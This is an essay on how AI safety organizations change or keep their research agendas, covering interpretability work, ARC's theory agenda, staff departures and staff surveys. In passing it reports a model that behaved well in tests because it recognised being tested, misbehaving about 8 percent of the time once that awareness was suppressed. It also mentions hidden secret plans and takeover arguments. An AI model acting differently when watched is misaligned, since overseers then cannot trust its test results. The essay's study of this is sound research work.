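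The team then tried using the autoencoders to detect users' harmful requests, a task unrelated to interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported this attempt in March 2025. The standard tool for the task is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations. The team expected a probe limited to a few dictionary entries to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental features of its training examples. To check, they trained both kinds of probe on some jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and tested them on others.

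The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe that used one dictionary entry could not fit its training examples. A probe that used about twenty entries could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

One disappointing task could be bad luck, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covered 113 classification tasks. Two members of the DeepMind team were among the co-authors. The researchers made the tasks harder in four ways: too few examples, too few examples of one class, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. On average, adding autoencoders to a set of five ordinary methods did not improve results. Under normal conditions, the selection procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of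 the 113 tasks, and overall performance fell slightly as a result.

These researchers wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they "really wanted SAEs [sparse autoencoders] to win". But they recalled that promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong ordinary method to compare against.

Smith and colleagues thought their own experiment was not enough to justify a change of direction, and also considered other groups' failures, the known flaws of autoencoders, and how few clear successes anyone had found. The team then made autoencoders a lower priority, though it still found them useful for spotting faults in datasets. It said it might return to them if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if somebody made significant progress on the core flaws.

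By December the team had given up the larger goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, partly because of an episode at Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to zero because the model had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and its activations on one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Autoencoders did no better than this crude method. Nanda (2025), the DeepMind team's leader, concluded from this in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers can do important work with a model's internals while understanding very little of them.

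The team now checks its progress with *proxy tasks*, concrete problems on today's models that stand in for a problem expected later. In one task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and challenge colleagues to discover it. The team still allows open-ended exploration but aims to see signs of success within two weeks. After that, anyone who wants to continue without a proxy task should set a new time limit, but only once.

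DeepMind's response fits principled specialization well. As evidence accumulated, the team first cut back work on one tool and later gave up a central goal. It published its reasons, along with its internal disagreement about how much undirected research to keep, and still calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several". However, the two-week limit applies to individual projects, and the team set no comparable limit for its new approach as a whole. In a few years, outsiders may find it just as hard to say whether pragmatic interpretability has failed.

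The table of predictions cannot show whether the team was responding to its results or to its employer, since a company may prefer work that improves its products. The team denies that its employer drove the move, saying that it has a lot of autonomy and that people outside AI companies had argued for the same approach. That is some evidence, but a team under pressure might say the same. The table also cannot show whether the researchers would make a harder move. This one is little evidence either way, because they kept their tools and chose problems that suited their skills, and so probably avoided most of the penalty that scientists face when they switch to a distant topic.

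### Those who carried on

Less than a week after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal defense of trying to understand networks fully. Gao compared present methods to debugging a program by printing one value at a time, whereas a real debugger lets the programmer see many mistaken assumptions at once. Gao also argued that an alignment method is more likely to keep working on future systems if its makers know why it works.

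As evidence of progress, Gao compared *circuits*, the parts of a network that produce a given behavior. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledged that the comparison is less direct because the new circuits come from models trained from scratch to be easy to read. Gao expects that the technique can be extended to existing models. Under Lakatos's test, the defense will be much stronger if that prediction comes true.

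Gao and Redwood drew opposite conclusions from much the same fact. Redwood lost confidence in interpretability partly because published explanations scored poorly on causal scrubbing, its own test. Gao wrote that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests available, and concluded that the field has a demanding target and plenty of room to improve. Researchers can use weaker tests for now and replace them as methods get better. Both readings are reasonable after a few years of work. Gao's would become less reasonable if scores on the strictest tests stayed at zero for another decade, but Gao did not say how long would be too long.

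Anthropic also continued. The May 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates* described a way to predict which dictionary entries will change a model's behavior when researchers adjust them. The June issue called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" and presented a new variety developed in the company's fellowship program. Anthropic asks readers to treat these reports like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, so they are better evidence of what the team is working on than of whether it will succeed.

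Anthropic's and DeepMind's approaches overlap, however. Anthropic's researchers did the Sonnet 4.5 work that DeepMind cites as a good example of pragmatism, and DeepMind still recommends autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

### What the disagreement is about

The disagreement is partly about what the tests measured. In an exchange about DeepMind's March results, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into readable concepts might not produce better probes. On this view, the experiment showed that readable concepts don't help much with this sort of task, which is a limitation of interpretability in general. A DeepMind researcher replied that the team had relied on many results together, and that uses for autoencoders should be easier to find if they were as good as people had hoped.

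Marks later noted that people had expected different things. Some had wanted a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, to check it for danger, and Marks agreed that they should now be much less hopeful. But Marks had always treated autoencoders as a rough way to group activations, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already. The same results therefore gave Marks less reason to change direction.

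Later evidence supports DeepMind on one point. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested autoencoders on artificial data with a known correct dictionary. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the correct entries, though they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. A team that judged its progress by how well the autoencoder rebuilt the data, as DeepMind did in early 2024, could therefore have thought it was doing well while missing nearly all the correct entries.

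But a practical test can mislead too. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, objects that interpretability methods must do the extra work of producing an explanation while competing with methods that don't. The work that survives is then whatever performs best, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. DeepMind's team also warns that researchers can overfit to a proxy task, for example by building a lie detector that catches only models that admit to lying.

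The teams also disagree about future systems. Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models, which makes general understanding more valuable. DeepMind's team thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models, so methods that work now have a good chance of working on them.

Different time limits explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. DeepMind's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and especially in the next two to five. A reader who supported Gao had a similar limit and thought an ambitious agenda was promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, though perhaps with AI doing much of the work. Amodei also thinks that AI is advancing faster than interpretability, but he concludes that researchers should hurry toward the ambitious goal, whereas DeepMind's team concludes that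 they should aim for something nearer.

Differences in skill and access explain some of the rest. Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic often begins with a loose question and uses a concrete task only to check the answer at the end. One project the team supervised went a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model's activations that tracks how much the model behaves like an assistant. DeepMind's two-week limit might have ended that project. DeepMind's team agrees that Lindsey's team can work with looser rules, because it has good judgment and is among the first to study the internals of new models, where there is more left to find.

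The continuing teams are therefore hard to classify. Gao's defense includes no stopping condition, but by the earlier invented figures this raises the probability of inertia only from 50 to 57 percent. Anthropic's fellows are working on an established method, as we would expect of new recruits under inertia, but a team that still believed in the method would assign them the same work. Both teams are also changing their techniques in response to known flaws. The table can show that they have not ignored the evidence about their methods, but not whether any result would make them give up the larger goal.

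That goal still needs people working on it if the portfolio argument is right. DeepMind's team urged other researchers to take its pragmatic approach because it thought too few did, though it admitted finding it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering was overcrowded. The field's publication records offer some evidence on that question.

### ARC's search for explanations

ARC shares the ambition that DeepMind gave up but has dropped the requirement that a person be able to understand the result. It wants explanations in a formal language, possibly as long as the network itself, that an algorithm can use to predict what the network will do. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simplified example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. A tester who runs the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ of them to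 see one catastrophe. Someone who knew from the model's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate the probability of each and multiply the three estimates, using about three million inputs.

ARC calls such an estimate *mechanistic*. It has no formal definition of the word, but the main rule is never to assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. For example, suppose a simple analysis of a network predicts an average output of 0, but a tester tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ until it found a reason in the network's structure for the other inputs to produce 1 too. This caution is appropriate for a model like the one that behaves well until 2032, though it looks absurd for an ordinary program.

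ARC's agenda has changed. It began by trying to get a model to report what it has learned, and by 2024 it had abandoned most of its early approaches. It then developed *heuristic explanations*, arguments that support an estimate without proving it. ARC says that until 2025 it had "no particular benchmark" for judging whether its methods were good enough.

It now has one, the *matching sampling principle*. If a tester runs a network on *N* random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is

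Var / *N*

where Var is the variance of the network's output. ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is a mechanistic method that does at least as well in about the same computing time, if it has a suitable explanation of the network's structure. Since an explanation could cheat by simply stating the answer, the method has to do well on average across many randomly chosen questions. ARC expects that a method able to match sampling everywhere would greatly outperform it on trained networks, which have far more structure to exploit.

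ARC and DeepMind's team had both worked for some time without a good measure of progress, and both adopted one. Results on DeepMind's measures counted against its old goal, while ARC chose a benchmark that follows from its theory. Sampling is a real competitor to ARC's methods on that benchmark, and anyone can check which does better. A critic could still say that the benchmark protects the agenda, since nobody outside ARC needed an answer to these particular problems.

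ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does, and it has opened a public contest to improve on its methods. However, random networks lack the extensive learned structure that dangerous networks will have. In a 2026 update, a researcher at ARC wrote that the organization did not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem" of how to identify learned structure and use it in an estimate. The researcher also wrote that ARC's old hope of detecting when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reason was now a lower priority, because apparently nobody there could explain how that would work.

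In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, former staff raised a deeper difficulty. An explanation of limited length has to leave things out. A model's secret plan might contribute nothing to its performance in training, so a method that looks for the causes of good performance could omit the plan. In 2026 someone who had returned to ARC replied that it now had much clearer answers, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

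In *Returning to ARC*, written in the summer of 2026, Christiano estimated a chance of about 10 percent that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers' work obsolete. He was fairly sure that good explanations of neural networks exist, but thought that finding them was probably not practical. Even so, he thought ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of catastrophe from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

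Christiano's case for such a long shot is a version of the portfolio argument. He put the chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 percent, and he expects many of them would fail together, which makes an unrelated approach more valuable. An outside assessment, *Have we already lost?* (2026), grouped ARC's agenda with ambitious interpretability and judged that neither had "really paid off in a massive way". Someone who gives a project a 10 percent chance of success should expect such a verdict most of the time, so this one is weak evidence that the bet was bad.

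ARC has come closer than the interpretability teams to saying what would change its mind. The 2026 update said that continued failure to find good examples of learned structure in simple models would be "a huge red flag". Christiano said that ARC would give up on any method whose compute requirements grow faster than those of training the network. He also thought that if the agenda was going to fail, there was a significant chance that ARC would know within six to twelve months. An early milestone, which ARC cannot yet reach, would be to explain AlgZoo, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

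If ARC's statements count as a checkable condition for stopping, the probability of inertia falls from 50 to 33 percent under the invented figures used earlier. The statements only partly qualify, because ARC has not said how many failures would be enough, and it could drop one method after another without dropping the agenda. The twelve months end in the summer of 2027. If ARC has made no progress on small trained networks by then, stopping would be the strongest evidence of principled specialization in the table, and continuing without explaining why would show that its conditions meant little.

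## What staff departures and moves show

Outsiders won't know until 2027 whether ARC keeps to its conditions for stopping. People inside an organization can often tell sooner whether its leaders respond to evidence, and some resign when they decide the leaders don't. Their resignations are evidence about inertia, but they are easy to misread.

### Leaving, arguing and fitting in

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who think an organization is getting worse can either leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and try to change it, which he called *voice*. Leaders can learn the reasons for discontent from people who use voice, but if people simply leave, they learn only that something is wrong. Hirschman thought that people complain less when leaving is easy, and that this can stop an organization from recovering. If a public school declines, for example, the parents who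 care most about quality may be the first to move their children to private schools, and the school then loses the people best able to say what went wrong.

In the psychologist Benjamin Schneider's 1987 model, an organization attracts people like its present members, hires the most similar of them, and loses those who do not fit (Jackson and Chung, 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*). Schneider expected such an organization to become ingrown and resistant to change.

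Suppose that twelve of an organization's twenty staff accept its threat model and eight doubt it. Over two years, three of the twelve and four of the eight leave, and the organization replaces all seven with people who accept the threat model. Agreement rises from 60 to 80 percent, though nobody has changed their mind.

The evidence for Schneider's model is mixed. Some later work supports the prediction that members grow more alike, but *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found that similarity of personality was unrelated to departures. But a threat model is more like an attitude than a personality trait. Jackson and Chung describe a study in which visible differences, such as gender, affected how well new teams worked, while differences in attitude mattered more once the members had spent time together. They also warn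 that an apparent effect of personality may be an effect of occupation. Similarly, an AI safety group that loses its engineers and keeps its theorists could appear to be losing its doubters.

A departure over strategy fits both explanations of why agendas persist. Suppose a researcher loses an argument about what the group should work on and joins another group that agrees with them. The first group may have weighed the argument and rejected it, in which case the move is healthy sorting and both groups now have people who believe in their work. Or the first group may never have seriously considered the argument and may now have one fewer critic. Organizations rarely publish evidence that would distinguish these cases, such as whether anyone answered the objection, though MIRI did publish its research manager's case against its turn to policy.

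### OpenAI's safety staff

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company. The team had been looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded it and spread its work across other groups. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Leike's complaint that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, replied that they needed to keep raising the level of safety work and were willing to delay releases. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Fortune had reported that the team never received the computing power it was promised.

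Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April, estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety were still there by August, Goldman reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said, though he could not speak for everyone who had left. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. He also warned those who remained about groupthink, because the majority's opinion and the company's incentives both influence which views seem reasonable there.

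One departure can also lead to another. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left that October after more than six years, and OpenAI dissolved his team. When the safety researcher Rosie Campbell resigned, she cited a change in culture after so many important colleagues had left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. Early departures make the organization less attractive to anyone who agrees with the people who left, much as in Hirschman's school example.

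In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Silence from people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they were content. Those who did speak may have been unusually angry or willing to lose money.

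More safety staff left over the next two years. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, who regarded the race to AGI as a risky gamble, had resigned. Gizmodo lists further changes, including the end of the Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned that July. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the same month, when the company put its safety and research teams under one vice president. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second such reorganization in less than two years.

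David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that AI companies need the rigor of nuclear plants, and OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

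Robinson comes close to accusing OpenAI of inertia, since he thinks it has kept a theory of change that no longer suits its systems. Leike and Kokotajlo had nearly the opposite complaint, that OpenAI was abandoning its safety plans as it became more commercial. These resignations therefore can't all be counted as signs of inertia, because some people left over what they saw as too much change.

Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was one of the company's longest-serving employees. At a company with so few veterans, the habits of the original staff probably don't explain why any agenda lasts. But rapid hiring could also explain his seniority, so his remark does not show how many people left.

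### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI within about a week and noted that the reasons varied.

Jacob Coxon's resignation that September is more informative because two colleagues publicly agreed with him and stayed. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan (2026) reported both colleagues' responses in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right that people there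 believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

These three people have similar threat models but different theories of change. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether. He rejected the argument that a company should keep building dangerous systems because its competitors would be less careful. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, though he said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His frankness counts against the idea that staff hide their doubts to protect the company's position, but it does not show that those doubts could change what the company does.

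Coxon also worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a model, so his departure is weak evidence about any safety agenda, but it did get people's attention. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public interest in AI risk in the following days, and calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies increased that interest further. Hirschman first treated exit and voice as alternatives, but he later recognized that they can work together. In East Germany in 1989, for example, mass emigration encouraged those who stayed to protest. Coxon's exit similarly prompted two senior colleagues to speak in public.

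Figures for Google DeepMind cover engineers in general, not just safety researchers. *#2 AI Labs* quotes an analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that engineers were nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. They were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic had kept 80 percent of its recruits for at least two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI.

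These engineers may have moved because they shared Anthropic's view of the danger, as Schneider's model would suggest. But Fortune (2025) also mentioned autonomy, flexible working, career prospects and the popularity of the company's models with programmers. Money may keep people there too. By September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. One researcher who left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic wrote about trying to stay financially comfortable with the idea of leaving Anthropic, and admitted there was some risk that owning equity would distort the researcher's incentives.

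### Redwood's ten departures

About ten people had left Redwood Research by March 2023, according to anonymous critics who assessed it that month. That was a large number for a group whose research staff had ranged from 6 to 15 over two years. Two of those who left had helped write the report on causal scrubbing, Redwood's method for testing explanations of neural networks.

The critics attributed many of these losses to Redwood's changes of direction, each of which led it to let several people go. They also described burnout, long trial periods and dismissals with little warning. Redwood disputed their claim that its leaders did not treat work culture as a priority.

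Redwood therefore had high turnover while being willing to abandon failing programs, which is the opposite of inertia. A group that never changed its agenda could keep all its staff for ten years, and it would look healthier than Redwood to anyone who counted departures without asking why people left.

### What the leavers disagreed about

| Departure | Complaint or reason reported | Main subject of the dispute |
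|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Too little computing power; products came before safety | Resources and priorities |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Company unready for AGI; research on risks hard to publish | Theory of change and openness |
| About ten people, Redwood, by 2023 | Changes of program, layoffs, burnout | Agenda and working conditions |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Companies are racing to superintelligence | Theory of change |
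| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Trial and error guarantees failures | Theory of change and culture |
| Three researchers, OpenAI, 2026 | Company says they mishandled information | Conduct |

None of these people is known to have left because they thought their organization had the wrong threat model. Kokotajlo came closest, because he thought OpenAI was fairly near AGI, but his main complaint was that the company was not ready for it.

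The three researchers in the last row were safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, reported the allegation that they had passed information to an outside safety organization. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company as saying its investigation had confirmed policy violations. A disagreement about safety may have contributed to the dismissals, but a dispute about confidentiality is not evidence of one.

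The shortage of disputes about threat models could mean that staff mostly share their organization's view of the danger, which would fit the explanation that organizations keep their agendas out of belief. But sorting would also produce this shortage, because people who reject the view seldom apply. Departures are also more likely to become public when the person leaving has decided that AI is about to kill everyone, since that person has a strong reason to publish a letter and newspapers have a strong reason to report it. People who decide that the danger was exaggerated can simply take another job, so those whose departures would reveal most about an outdated threat model may be the least likely to explain themselves.

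### One large employer

Departures can make the field more varied, as when former OpenAI staff started ARC and Anthropic, but the field becomes less varied when many people move to the same organization.

The April 2026 assessment of whether the field had already lost argued that Anthropic now employs most of AI safety's talent, weighted by skill. Its author thought Anthropic had the largest share in 2024, but less than half, and concluded that the AI safety community "does not really have an independent existence" outside the company. One reader called this an exaggeration, since there are many other safety organizations. Another thought the claim was plausible for technical work but false for governance, policy and public opinion. A third pointed out that some of the most worrying behavior doesn't appear in small models, so researchers without access to the best models are at a disadvantage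 even if there are many of them.

There is no agreed way to weight researchers by skill, so the claim is one informed person's impression. Headcounts do not settle it either. In March, Olson guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Four months later, Anthropic said that it alone had hundreds of people dedicated to safety, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). Anthropic would employ a very large share of the field if both counts covered the same sort of work, but its figure seems to include people who test for misuse, such as experts in biology or explosives, few of whom would count as alignment researchers.

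If the claim is roughly right, it weakens the portfolio argument, which requires that different approaches do not all fail together. Anthropic can divide its researchers among several approaches, as its 2023 essay proposed, but the researchers still depend on the same management, income and access to models. Most of them also work on the premise, which Coxon rejected, that it helps to have a careful company at the frontier.

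Concentrating researchers in one company can lower the field's chance of success even when that company works on both threats. In the earlier example of forty researchers, with 24 on threat A and 16 on threat B, the field succeeds with probability 0.88. If one company employs thirty of them and another group employs ten, both divide their staff in the same proportions, and each has a 20 percent chance of contributing nothing, perhaps because it closes or stops publishing, the probability falls to 0.75. With four employers of ten researchers each, facing the same risk, it would be 0.80.

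The choices of the ten outsiders matter more. If the company puts all thirty of its people on A, and we ignore the risk that an employer contributes nothing, the field succeeds with probability 0.85 when the outsiders work on B and 0.69 when they also work on A. The more a field concentrates in one company, the more it gains from small groups that keep working on something else. This is a good argument for MIRI and ARC to keep their agendas different from Anthropic's, though it applies equally well if they do so out of habit.

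### Following researchers who move

Resignation letters mostly show why people left, but the work researchers do next can show whether an agenda depended on them or on their old employer's routines.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of one group's papers are about AI control, compared with 20 percent of another's. Six researchers move from the first group to the second for reasons unrelated to their topics, such as a partner's job in another city. Control made up 80 percent of their papers before the move and makes up 65 percent afterwards. That drop of 15 points is a quarter of the 60-point gap between the groups, so the employer seems to account for about a quarter of the difference and who works there for the rest.

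If their share had fallen to 20 percent, the employer would account for the whole difference. Such an agenda could persist after the people working on it stopped believing in it, which must be possible for the charge of inertia to hold. But managers with excellent reasons for an agenda also assign people to it, and a new employer may offer access to models that make different work possible. The test shows whether agendas persist because of people or organizations, and finding that organizations are responsible would be only the first step toward showing inertia. Even researchers who keep the same topic after moving could do so because of belief, skill or habit.

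Moves that people make in order to change topic exaggerate the employer's influence. Suppose four more researchers at the first group join the second because they have lost interest in control, and control falls from 80 to 20 percent of their papers. The average across all ten movers is then 47 percent after the move, a drop of 33 of the 60 points between the groups. The employer now seems to account for 55 percent of the difference instead of 25, although those four had lost interest in control before they moved. Christiano's move from OpenAI to ARC was probably of this kind, since he went from leading a team that worked on language models to founding a group devoted to theory.

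People who move in order to keep their topic create the opposite bias: a study that included many of them would underestimate how much employers influence research. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and kept working on much the same problem. This shows that his interest in it did not depend on OpenAI, but he had chosen an employer that would let him continue.

The best evidence would come from people who had to move for some other reason. Kokotajlo told Goldman that when OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, some members who stayed at the company joined other teams that let them work on similar projects, so they at least kept their agenda. Redwood's layoffs are weaker evidence because it let people go when it dropped their programs, which gave many of them a reason to change topic anyway. Layoffs that followed the loss of a grant would be better evidence, provided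 the funder's difficulties had nothing to do with the research. Redwood, for instance, never received $6.6 million that the FTX Future Fund had awarded it, but the critics did not trace any of the ten departures to that loss.

Anyone running the test would also have to compare the movers with colleagues who stayed, because the whole field's topics change as AI does. Papers published soon after a move often report work from the previous job, which makes topics look more persistent than they are. Someone who moves from a company to a nonprofit may seem to change topic only because the company had not allowed publication. The samples are also small. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in 2026, apparently over confidentiality rather than their topics, so their next papers will be unusually good evidence, but they will cover only three people.

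## What surveys of staff beliefs show

Following researchers from job to job is slow, and few of them move for reasons unrelated to their research topics. Surveying staff is quicker, and anonymous answers could reveal any differences between their private and public beliefs. But few staff surveys have been published. Of the six organizations described at the start, DeepMind and MIRI have released some results, both from small polls.

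### Polls inside DeepMind and MIRI

In 2022 Yudkowsky published 43 numbered arguments for expecting AGI to end in ruin. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives anonymous ratings and comments from eight members of the team, who rated how far they agreed with the arguments. All eight had read Yudkowsky's list, but some rated the original arguments and others rated short summaries. The ratings for each argument are sorted from agreement to disagreement, so readers cannot follow one person's answers through the list.

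The team mostly agreed with nine of the arguments. For example, it accepted that AI will not stop at the human level, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training a system on an exact objective does not make it pursue that objective. The team mostly rejected four, including the argument that somebody must carry out a "pivotal act", a drastic step that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous AI. It agreed that the period of danger had to end, but did not think a few people had to end it by acting alone.

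The surveyed staff were divided on sixteen arguments, including whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI, whether some problems would appear only above a certain level of intelligence, and whether a powerful AI would think in concepts alien to people.

The ratings are hard to interpret because people often accepted Yudkowsky's argument but not his conclusion. For instance, he argued that finding a plan to kill everyone inside a medium-strength system would not tell anyone how to build a stronger system without such a plan. Several staff mostly agreed, but one added that the discovery would still transform the debate about risk among researchers, companies and governments. The team wrote that it should have collected two ratings for each statement, one for agreement with the statement and one for agreement with what it implies about the danger.

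Eight DeepMind employees were divided over more than a third of the list. They were only part of the team and spoke for themselves, but their answers suggest that the agenda there did not depend on everyone sharing one threat model.

The survey's organizer later commented that the pattern of agreement probably still held for the current team, perhaps with some shift toward disagreement, but had not repeated the survey. The organizer had also become somewhat more hopeful about global cooperation, and was surprised by how little current language models tended to pursue goals by whatever means work. The team had been divided on both questions, so a new survey could give quite different results if colleagues had also changed their minds.

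The organizer of the DeepMind survey hoped other groups would take it too, but apparently none did, so the results can't show whether DeepMind's staff differ from staff elsewhere.

In the autumn of 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away they thought AGI was. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. One researcher answered 52 years, which raised the mean. If ten people took part, the other nine averaged about 10.4 years.

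The median forecast at MIRI was AGI in about 2032. McLean listed other forecasts of human-level AI made around the same time, with medians of 2031 and 2032 on two forecasting sites and 2047 in a much larger survey of AI researchers. The definitions differed, but MIRI's researchers seem to have had much the same expectations about timing as hobbyist forecasters. MIRI's distinguishing belief is that superhuman AI would be lethal by default, and it published no figures on how many of its staff share that belief. The answer of 52 years shows that someone could work at MIRI without expecting AGI soon.

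### Beliefs by employer

The best comparison of staff beliefs between employers is a survey by Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI. In May 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two academic centers, and to some people who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

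| Employer named | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Any other | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| None | 17 | 45% | 35% |

OpenAI's median, taken alone, was also 26 percent. The clearest difference is therefore between MIRI and the other employers, which may have differed little from one another.

These figures are rough. Bensinger sent the questions to 17 people at MIRI, but only five respondents named it as their employer, and nobody named DeepMind. Another 17 respondents named no employer, and some of them may have worked at MIRI or DeepMind. Bensinger also warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied, and that some respondents may have leaned toward the high estimates they knew Bensinger held.

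Another survey from about the same time shows how much the wording and the choice of respondents matter. Its organizers asked 75 people about any existential catastrophe due to AI, whether from deliberate misuse or misaligned systems. This broader question should have produced higher estimates than Bensinger's, but the median was 10 percent, compared with 30 percent for his question. The organizers had offered fourteen possible answers below 10 percent and only two above 90, and just one respondent named MIRI as an employer. If two organizations each polled their own staff in their own words, the wording alone could produce a gap this large.

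### How much of the disagreement lies between organizations

Averages for each employer leave out how much colleagues disagree with one another. A better measure is the share of the variation in beliefs that lies between organizations. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is: subtract the average from each number, square the results, and average the squares. The share is then

variance of the organizations' averages / variance of all the answers

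with each organization's average weighted by its number of staff.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight people work at two organizations and give these percentages for the chance of an AI catastrophe:

| Arrangement | First organization | Second organization | Share between organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by view | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 83% |
| Mixed | 10, 40, 60, 90 | 20, 30, 70, 80 | 0% |

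When people are grouped by view, the organizations' averages are 75 and 25. Each is 25 points from the overall average of 50, so the variance between them is 25², or 625. The variance of all eight answers is 750, so differences between the organizations account for 625/750, or 83 percent, of the total. In the mixed arrangement both organizations average 50, so that share is zero, even though the eight answers are the same.

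If where people work explained almost none of the variation in their views, that would count strongly against belief as the reason organizations keep different threat models. MIRI and Redwood, for example, would employ people with about the same mix of views, so the difference between their threat models would have to come from their leaders, their funders, their staff's skills or their habits. If each organization's staff believe in its threat model, we would expect where people work to explain much of the variation.

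Bensinger's published averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the variance in answers from the 27 people who named an employer lies between MIRI staff and the other 22, treated as one group. If the standard deviation within each group was 20 points, the difference between the groups would account for about half the variance. If it was 30 points, the share would be about 30 percent.

Small samples also exaggerate the share, because groups differ by chance. Dividing 27 people at random among five employers would give a share of about 15 percent on average. MIRI's lead in Bensinger's survey is probably too large to be due to chance, but five people are too few for a precise figure.

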